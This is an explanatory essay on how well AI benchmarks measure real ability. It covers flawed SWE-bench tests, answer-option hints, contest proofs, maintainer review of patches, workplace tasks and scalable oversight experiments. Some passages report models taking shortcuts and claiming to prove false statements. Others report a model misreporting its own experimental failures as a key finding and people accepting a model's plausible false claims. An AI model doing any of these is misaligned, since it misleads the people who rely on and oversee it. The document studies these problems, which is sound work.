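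In a second control, Claude was allowed to leave the tests unchanged and was not shown the two models' findings. It changed none of the tests for the 79 unflagged tasks, so none of their failed patches passed. With the same instructions, it loosened the tests for 82 of 108 flagged tasks, and 49% of their failed patches then passed. This supports the flags, but Claude was one of the two models that chose them, so the agreement is partly Claude repeating its own judgement.

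If every patch that passes only after a flagged task's tests are loosened is correct, each of the top 30 systems should get credit for 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the systems would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu present this as an upper limit because a patch can pass a loosened test and still be wrong. A typical one of these systems originally passed about 372 tasks and would gain 45. If its original passes were also all correct, the original tests rejected about 11% of its correct patches.

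### How many tasks are flawed?

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are flawed. Aggarwal and Hu's results show how much the choice of tasks matters. Their procedure flagged 85% of the tasks that no top system solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems solved.

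Earlier estimates were lower. Epoch AI put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found 1 case in 27, about 4%. A sample of 27 is too small to rule out a rate as high as 18%, so METR's result is consistent with OpenAI's 16.4%. Epoch AI's estimate is harder to reconcile with that figure. OpenAI's reviewers concentrated on the tasks most likely to be flawed and examined each at least six times, so they probably found problems that a lighter check would miss. OpenAI and Epoch AI may also have set different thresholds for what counts as an error.

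Even a correct count of flawed tasks would not give the false rejection rate, because systems sometimes pass flawed tasks. On average, 31% of the top 30 systems solved each task that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. The more often systems happen to choose the detail that the test requires, the less the flaw lowers their scores.

### Rankings under stricter and looser tests

SWE-ABS and the regrading study rescored the same five leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified. In the last column, every patch that passed the loosened tests counts as correct.

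| System | Original score | With SWE-ABS's stricter tests | With loosened tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 87.8% |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 86.0% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 84.4% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 83.8% |

The original scores span 2.4 points, but the corrections move individual scores by 7 to 17 points. Live-SWE-agent ranks first under the stricter tests, and TRAE ranks first under the looser ones. Atlassian's agent is last of the five in one column and a close second in the other. The original ranking is therefore weak evidence about which system is best at fixing bugs.

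Averaging the two corrected scores would not recover the true ranking, because each correction deals with only one kind of error, and a patch that passes a loosened test might fail one of the stricter ones. The two approaches can even conflict. If a bug report does not say whether a password can be a number, someone who starts from the reference solution would see a new test with a numeric password as better coverage, while someone who starts from the bug report would remove it as overspecified.

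## Does a correct answer show the ability that was meant to be measured?

Even if a checker makes no mistakes, its answer key is right and no answers have leaked, a system can give a correct answer without having the ability the test was meant to measure. It may have guessed, taken a hint from the format of the question, or made a mistake that happened not to change the result.

### Guessing when few answers are plausible

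Some questions have few plausible answers even without a list of options. A student asked how many real solutions an equation has might guess 0, 1, 2 or 3 if they can't solve it. Suppose a test has 100 questions like this, a system guesses whenever it can't work out the answer, and one guess in five is right.

| Questions the system can solve | Lucky guesses | Score | Share of correct answers that are guesses |
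|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 84% | 5% |
| 40 | 12 | 52% | 23% |
| 10 | 18 | 28% | 64% |

Guesses barely affect the best system's score, but they make up nearly two-thirds of the weakest system's correct answers. The checker is right every time, but the algebra is the same as for false acceptance, with a = 0.20 and r = 0. An evaluator who knows how often guesses succeed can therefore correct the score in the same way.

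Correcting a score for guessing doesn't show which answers were guesses, and it is hard to know how often guesses succeed. A system that can rule out half of the plausible answers will guess right twice as often. Ruling them out takes some knowledge, but perhaps not the ability the test was meant to measure.

### What the options give away

Multiple-choice questions make guessing easier, and the options can contain hints. If three options repeat a popular myth in different words and the fourth contradicts it, the fourth is probably right, whatever the question was. Options can also reveal a mistake. If a system calculates 48 but the only options are 24, 36, 60 and 72, it can reject its answer and try again.

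In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options reveal by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They tested it on the options from questions outside its training set.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|
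| MMLU (exam questions) | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 41% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% |

MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten. This should have made guessing harder, but accuracy when answering from the options alone, without the question, rose slightly. This is probably because the wrong options GPT-4 Turbo wrote differ from the right ones in ways that another model can learn.

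These results show how well a model can do from the options when trained to exploit them, but not that models normally rely on such hints. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) found that other models without such training could also beat a simple baseline without seeing the question, sometimes by inferring it from the options. But *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) found no sign that 12 models relied on the options alone when they were also given the question. That test covered 820 commonsense questions, so the finding may not apply to harder subjects.

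Answer options can still help a model that reads the question. Chandak and colleagues observed that models typically work out an answer first, then try again or go through the options one by one if their answer is not listed. A model asked the same question at work has no list to check its answer against.

Evaluators can remove the options from multiple-choice questions and have a model grader compare each free answer with the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on difficult mathematics problems. They measured how well each method agreed with a program that compares mathematical expressions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple-choice results reached only 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option on questions it could not answer without the options. A model grader without the reference answer reached 0.72, and a very small grader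 with it reached 0.97.

Another method asked the model to judge each option separately. To pass a question, the model had to accept the right option and reject all the others. The model's total score was about 50%, close to the 52% it got with free answers, but it often got different questions right under the two methods, so agreement between them was only 0.43.

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, some model graders given the reference answer agreed with human graders about as well as two humans agreed with each other. The humans were also comparing answers with the reference, so this agreement shows that models can make the comparison, but not that the reference is correct. When the multiple-choice options were removed, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% and the ranking of models changed.

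Many multiple-choice questions have more than one correct answer without their options. "Which of these is a mammal?", for example, would have thousands. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with one specific answer, which removed more than half of them and left a larger share from science and mathematics. The free-answer version is therefore a better test of the ability to answer questions, but it covers a narrower range of subjects.

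### From contest answers to contest proofs

Asking for a full solution makes it much harder to pass by guessing. In early 2025, leading models matched top human contestants on the AIME, an American mathematics contest that asks only for numerical answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires proofs. Each model attempted every problem four times. Two experts marked each solution out of 7, with partial credit, so the maximum score for all six problems was 42.

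The best model averaged 12.6 points, and seven of the 11 scored 2.0 or less. Models often skipped essential steps as "trivial", or checked a pattern in a few small cases and assumed that it always held. Generalizing this way can produce the right number in a contest like the AIME, but it doesn't prove that the answer is correct. One model correctly worked out that the answer to a problem was all even numbers, then gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single final answer.

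The USAMO is also harder than the AIME, so the low scores don't isolate the effect of asking for proofs. They are also badly out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the evaluation platform MathArena, gives results from spring 2026:

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
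| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by 4 points on final answers and by 48 points on proofs. Six problems are too few to rank the models reliably, but a gap this large suggests that the final-answer scores did not reflect a real difference between them.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July, systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu received full marks from the official graders, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. Jurnalul.ro's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) adds that four other models got full marks in an investor's test graded by AI agents. Claude Fable 5 also solved all six problems in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), where models audited the proofs and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

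Model graders have improved too, though not equally. In 2025, Claude 3.7 gave OpenAI's o1-pro 21.0 points for USAMO solutions that experts gave 1.2. In 2026, GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0%, the same as the final human-reviewed score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. The human reviewers were checking marks from a panel of models that included GPT-5.4, which may have inflated the agreement.

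Part of a mathematician's job is to judge whether a statement is true. Even a perfect contest score doesn't show that a system can do this, because the statements in contest proof problems are always true. The last column of the table comes from a test of this ability. Its developers took statements from recent research papers, made them false, for instance by reversing an implication, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or admitted that it had no proof. Claude Opus 4.6 earned nearly half the marks on the USAMO but claimed to prove more than 95% of the false statements.

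### How often does a right answer hide a wrong argument?

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of asking for proofs from the difficulty of the problems by having expert judges read the reasoning behind correct final answers. Requiring a valid proof as well ruled out 8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers and almost 30% of o3's.

The judges made mistakes too. Two judges marking the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. Correcting for this with the Rogan–Gladen formula reduces Gemini's loss to about 3%, while o3's remains above 25%. Two models with the same number of correct answers could therefore differ greatly in how often their arguments were valid.

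In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts, which are solutions that reach the right answer but replace an essential step with a guess, a search or an unsupported formula. A valid method that differs from the reference solution does not count as a shortcut, but the boundary is hard to draw. In one of their examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, about 200,162, and tries primes near that value until the product matches. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the model searched instead of using number theory. However, a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is right.

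A panel of models judged 3,528 solutions to contest problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of each model's correct answers as shortcuts. The share tended to be larger for weaker models, as in the guessing example. Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam questions.

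Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified, while wrongly flagging only 17% of sound solutions. But these errors cancel out only when about 30% of solutions are shortcuts. When the true share is lower, the panel overestimates it. For GPT-5.5, correcting for the errors would lower the share from 21% to about 9%. This estimate is rough, because the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so it can't have wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones there.

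The team also told three leading models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline to answer. With the strictest instructions, the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost correct answers had therefore relied on shortcuts, but the models also lost some answers that they could derive properly.

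*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) found far fewer lucky answers in physics. The study examined 237 step-by-step solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained an error, but only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In most of the others, the model had corrected the error, or the error was on a side issue or too small to affect the result.

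One of the two lucky solutions had to count how many values in a physical model lie below 14. The AI wrongly argued that two of the values were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still right because both are below 14. Asking for the values themselves would have exposed the mistake.

The two studies used different standards. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just for lacking support, while Ren and colleagues treated an unsupported formula as a shortcut if deriving it was the point of the question. Their physics results are also closer than their overall results. In the experiment with three leading models, Ren and colleagues' panel flagged 5.2% of correct physics answers, compared with 2 of 154 (1.3%) in Yeadon and colleagues' study.

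Evaluators can avoid some of these disputes by stating in the question what they will grade. In *PHYRD* (2026), a physics benchmark, a correct formula is not enough if the question also asks for its derivation. Graders accept any valid derivation and ignore an error that the solution explicitly corrects.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Proof assistants such as Lean can check mathematics without a reference answer. Evaluators write the theorem in a formal language, and the AI system writes a proof in the same language. Lean accepts any valid proof, including one no person has thought of, and rejects one with a gap, however persuasively it is written.

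As with proofs about programs, the formal statement may not be the one the evaluators meant. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A system could therefore prove in Lean that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. The proof would be valid in Lean but would not answer the original question.

Questions that ask for both an answer and a proof create another difficulty. Suppose a problem asks for all whole numbers k that make a certain expression a whole number. If the formal version leaves a blank for the answer, a system could write "all k that make the expression a whole number", which is true but useless. Including the answer in the formal version avoids this, but then the system no longer has to find it.

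Evaluators therefore need to check the formal statement separately. For MathArena's Lean benchmark, a model translated claims from recent papers into Lean, and a human expert checked each translation. A program called Comparator then checked that systems had not changed the statement's meaning. *Magenta* (2026), which describes a system that combines ordinary mathematical reasoning with Lean, counted an IMO solution as complete only if Lean accepted the proof and a model judge found that the proof matched the original problem and the full informal solution. This brings back a grader that can make mistakes, but Lean still checks whether the formal proof is valid.

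Failing to produce a Lean proof is weak evidence that a system can't do the mathematics. GPT-5.5 answered 74.1% of MathArena's research questions that have a final answer, but proved only 17.1% of the research statements in Lean. The two sets of questions were different, and some of the Lean proofs might take thousands of lines of code because nobody had formalised the necessary background. The Lean score therefore depends partly on skill at formalisation, which is relevant only if the evaluators want to measure it.

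Even a valid proof of the right statement does not show how original the work was. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another AI system translated the proofs into Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), some of the problems already had published solutions, and one had appeared in a Chinese team selection test in 2012. Lean confirmed that the proofs were correct, but it could not show whether the problems were still open.

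### Does it matter how the system got there?

Some people care only whether an answer is right and useful. Chandak and colleagues argue that evaluations should measure the responses models produce, because users rely on those. They were criticising multiple choice, but their argument can also apply to how a system reaches its answer. Someone who needs the six primes can multiply them to confirm the answer and has no reason to care that the system searched for them. Requiring the expected method could also penalise a system for finding a better one.

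Others care how a system reaches its answers because they use scores to predict how it will do on new cases. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined how solvers reached their answers on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, which received the grids as numbers, solved 77.1%, while people who saw them as images solved 73.0%. But when also asked for the rule, the models gave the intended one considerably less often than people did.

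In one puzzle, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead got the correct answer by taking the least common colours, sorting them by their code numbers and returning the second smallest. If a new row contained colours 3, 5 and 8 in that order, both rules would return 5. If the order were 5, 3, 8, the intended rule would return 3, but Claude's rule would still return 5.

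A score can also understate an ability. When the models received the puzzles as images, o3 solved only 5.6% of them without programming tools. But a substantial share of the rules the models gave were the intended ones, so some failures came from applying the intended rule incorrectly.

The two views conflict less if evaluators say which new cases they have in mind. A system that gets half its marks by guessing among four options will probably do about as well on another test of the same kind, but worse when a user asks a question without options. The search for six primes works because consecutive primes of that size are close together, so it would be useless for factoring a number whose prime factors differ greatly in size. A system's method matters more when users have to trust answers that nobody will check than when they can check every answer themselves.

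Evaluators can ask a system to explain its method, but explanations are harder to grade than answers. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first faulty one. A correct answer can also make errors in the explanation easier to miss. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash detected 93.5% of faulty mathematics solutions when the final answer was wrong, but only 83% when it was right. The explanation also may not describe how the system produced its answer.

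Sometimes a better-chosen question makes the explanation unnecessary. The intended rule and Claude's rule give different answers for the row 5, 3, 8, so an ordinary answer key is enough to mark the result.

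## Is work that passes the checker good enough for real use?

A patch can fix a bug and pass every test but still be code that a software project's maintainers would not want to keep. SWE-bench's tests don't check whether other people can read the code or whether it follows the project's conventions. Maintainers care about both because they have to maintain the code afterwards.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). METR mixed in 47 reference solutions, which the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave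 the main reason.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. They rated the average human patch 90% of the way to mergeable, so they probably rejected many of the others over small matters of judgement. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a checker that rejects 32% of good work and never accepts bad work.

The average acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, about 42% of the passing patches were not good enough to merge, which METR describes as roughly half.

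It is clearer that a gap exists than how large it is. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. This assumption rests partly on the small check mentioned earlier, in which the tests rejected valid work on only 1 task in 27. Aggarwal and Hu's later experiment with loosened tests suggests that good patches fail more often than this. If maintainers accepted every patch that passed the loosened tests, a typical leading system would gain about 9 points, which would shrink a 24-point gap to about 15. This comparison is rough because the two studies covered different systems.

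### Why maintainers refused the patches

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug, and others fixed it but broke other code, so wrong code had passed the tests. Maintainers mostly rejected the rest for poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's standards, which better tests of behaviour would not catch.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches barely more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, though many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in this area.

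METR found weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score. The data are too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

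The gap greatly affects another common measure, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when the tests were used to judge success and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged it. Both figures are rough because few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long.

The agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, which is the study's most important limit. Human developers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments, and the human patches in the study were the final versions that projects merged. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. A better prompt or one round of feedback might have fixed many of the patches.

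Other features of the study could have biased the results in different directions. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told them not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

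### An earlier study with stricter standards

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had made a similar but smaller comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the human developers' tests. METR staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

One task was to write a function that applies an operation to every element of a list. The reviewers found nothing wrong with the agent's core code, but it lacked adequate tests and documentation and broke the project's formatting rules. They estimated that a person would need 30 minutes to fix these problems.

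| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Outside the core function, the attempts that passed the tests had about as many problems as those that failed. If this held in a larger sample, passing the tests would be very weak evidence of quality in the rest of the work. The passing attempts were still useful, because the reviewers estimated that fixing each one would take 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task.

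The 2025 result, in which none of 15 attempts was acceptable, is hard to compare with the 2026 result because only four of those attempts had passed the tests. Four rejections in a row would not be very surprising even if half of all passing patches were acceptable. The standards and the tasks also differed. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, a fault that the maintainers in 2026 were told to ignore, and the human versions of the 2025 tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in 2026. The 2026 study is better evidence of how large the gap is between passing the tests and being acceptable, because actual maintainers judged many more patches without knowing their source.

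### Judging work that has no key

Most professional work comes with neither tests nor an answer key. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to evaluate AI on such work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

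For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the model's work against the human's without being told which was which. The human's work is a point of comparison rather than a reference answer, since a submission can be completely different from it and still win. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

Expert grading is expensive. OpenAI collected three attempts per task from each model and had three experts grade each attempt. That made 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour. The grades are also noisy, because two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute. They also could not completely hide where the work came from. For example, OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

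A win rate doesn't measure whether the work was good enough to use, because both versions might be unusable or both excellent. To find out what a loss meant, the team had more experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of the losing submissions as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. They thought another 23% were better than the human's work. Most of the rest were weaker than the human's work but still good enough to use.

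Without an answer key, the user also has to spend time checking the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than an expert. But if an expert lets GPT-5 try once, spends 109 minutes reviewing the result, and does the whole task by hand when it isn't good enough, the average time falls only from 404 minutes to about 360. This assumes that GPT-5's win rate of 39% is the chance that its work is good enough. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been quicker working alone. The estimate leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

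Those models are now old. OpenAI has since built an internal version with longer assignments, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. For the reasons above, it is hard to tell from a gain in win rate how much more of the work is usable.

Epoch AI uses an absolute standard instead. It gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and grades the results by hand against the criteria it would expect an employee to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, it tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The highest scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

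*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that 65% still counts as failure because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that matter. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Even if most of the experiment were sound, a reader would come away with a false conclusion.

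In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that newer models also fell short, with none of six meeting the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so they could not have replaced the human graders.

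The result "none on any task" partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch had removed a task that asked for a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will always make automation look further away than it is. A handful of tasks from one research organisation also can't represent office work in general.

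### Do tasks with a key represent tasks without one?

A benchmark that relies on reference answers or test cases can only include tasks for which someone can write them. If systems do better on those tasks than on the rest of a job, the score will overstate how well they do the whole job, even if every answer is graded correctly.

Let s be the share of a job's tasks that have a key, C the system's success rate on them, and U its success rate on the others. Its success rate on the whole job is sC + (1 − s)U. The benchmark measures only C, which overstates success on the whole job by (1 − s)(C − U). If 40% of the tasks have a key and the system succeeds on 80% of those but only 50% of the others, it succeeds on 62% of all tasks, 18 points below its benchmark score. If U is unknown, its success rate on the whole job could be anywhere from 32% to 92%.

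There are two reasons to expect C to be higher than U. To write an answer key, somebody has to state exactly what the task requires, which removes some of the difficulty. Developers can also train systems on tasks that are easy to check, as Wei emphasises in the verifier's law. METR similarly suggested in 2025 that training against automatic scores might make systems better at work that a program can score than at other work.

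But benchmark developers also select tasks for difficulty, which lowers C. BrowseComp's writers kept only questions that existing models failed. Epoch AI describes another case in APEX-Agents, whose tasks were written by bankers, consultants and lawyers. Its developers used language models to make the tasks harder, and Epoch could not tell how much this made them differ from actual work. A benchmark made only of checkable tasks can therefore still understate what a system can do.

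Some evidence suggests that clear instructions raise scores. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote GDPval's requests to leave out details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. The new requests were 42% as long, and GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The comparison is fairly clean because the underlying work stayed the same. GDPval's usual scores may therefore overstate how well models would do in jobs where people have to find out for themselves what is needed. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified, and GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues or on unwritten knowledge.

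In Epoch's tests, Hong and colleagues also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that called for judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart. But the open-ended tasks may simply have been harder, for people as well as models. To tell whether checkability or difficulty explains the gap, researchers would need to compare models on checkable and uncheckable tasks that people find equally difficult.

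GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have similar benchmark results but score 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks. This suggests that if benchmarks overstate how well models do real work, they don't do so equally for every model. Part of the difference could be chance, because Epoch used so few tasks, but a customer choosing between the two would be unwise to rely on the benchmark index alone.

All 95 tasks in METR's maintainer study had tests, so the study provides little evidence about tasks without them. It does show that a checker can miss part of what matters within a task. METR notes that the tasks in its 2025 study may also have been unusually well defined, since it chose only tasks that had developer-written tests. Both studies could therefore overstate how well the same systems would have done on ordinary requests.

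AI systems can also improve at work that has no answer key. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an AI system's freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animations, are at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of these projects than earlier ones. Even if U rises along with C, the benchmark will overstate performance on the whole job as long as U is lower than C.

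### Hiding the key from the overseer

Expert judgement can measure U only for work that experts are able to judge. Scalable oversight is the problem of how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers can study it on questions with known answers by withholding those answers from the person judging.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021 and called it "sandwiching". The model must be better at the task than the people supervising it, but worse than experts. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice out of a model without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Doctors would judge the advice only at the end.

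Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simpler version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, with an answer key instead of experts. Participants chatted with a model that often made mistakes, then answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from the MMLU exam set. The others came from the QuALITY set and were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult.

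| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with its best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model's help | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its long arguments, and to ask about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time so that it would not repeat itself. On the stories, they asked it for quotations they could look up.

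The participants' confidence was less reliable. When their combined answer to an MMLU question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some had accepted plausible but false claims from the model because they knew too little to check them. The researchers could detect this overconfidence because they had an answer key. Someone supervising a model without one would have only the confidence to judge an answer by.

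The experiment was also small, with five participants for each set of questions. Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group who had beaten the model without help, because the design requires people who know less than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after each question so that participants could learn which strategies worked. This feedback probably taught them little about the subject matter, since accuracy barely rose between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But it meant they didn't have to do the hardest part of real oversight, which is deciding without feedback that a method is good enough to rely on.

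Later experiments have tried more structured kinds of help, such as debates in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand, so that answers they already knew would not be credited to the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong on more than two questions in five. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its statistical test does not support that claim (p = 1.0), so it remains unclear whether the benefit transfers.

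How well debate works matters a great deal for oversight, because judges would use it on questions whose answers nobody has. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about weak judges than the first study. In its set-up, the judge sees a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and only has to decide whether the answer is right. But the paper also cites research on four oversight games. In that research, debate did best for a given gap in ability, though every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger. If that pattern holds, a success rate measured on current questions would overstate how well debate will work with stronger systems.

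*Confirmation bias* (2025) finds, in two studies of human judges, that it is hard to give useful help to people who can already see the answer of an AI system that is usually right. Bowman and colleagues' participants noticed something similar, and some asked for facts and definitions first so that the model would not lead them towards a wrong answer.

Hidden-key experiments can only use questions that somebody can answer for certain, so they are subject to the same selection as any benchmark with a key. A method that helps people pick the right option in an exam may not help them judge a research plan or an economic policy. The model in Bowman and colleagues' experiment also wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Debate tests the effect of misleading arguments to some extent, since one side has to argue for a wrong answer.

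### Planting a known flaw

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described a way to do without a full answer key in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). A good test of oversight needs tasks that are real, that people cannot evaluate unaided, and that have a known truth to compare their verdicts with. The last two requirements pull against each other. The solution, which Leike credits to the researcher William Saunders, is to make one small part of the truth known:

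1. Take a real request and a model's response to it.
2. Have a person or an AI system insert a subtle flaw into a copy of the response.
3. Show each evaluator either the original or the flawed copy, chosen at random. Some evaluators get AI help and others do not.
4. Compare how often the two groups find the flaw.

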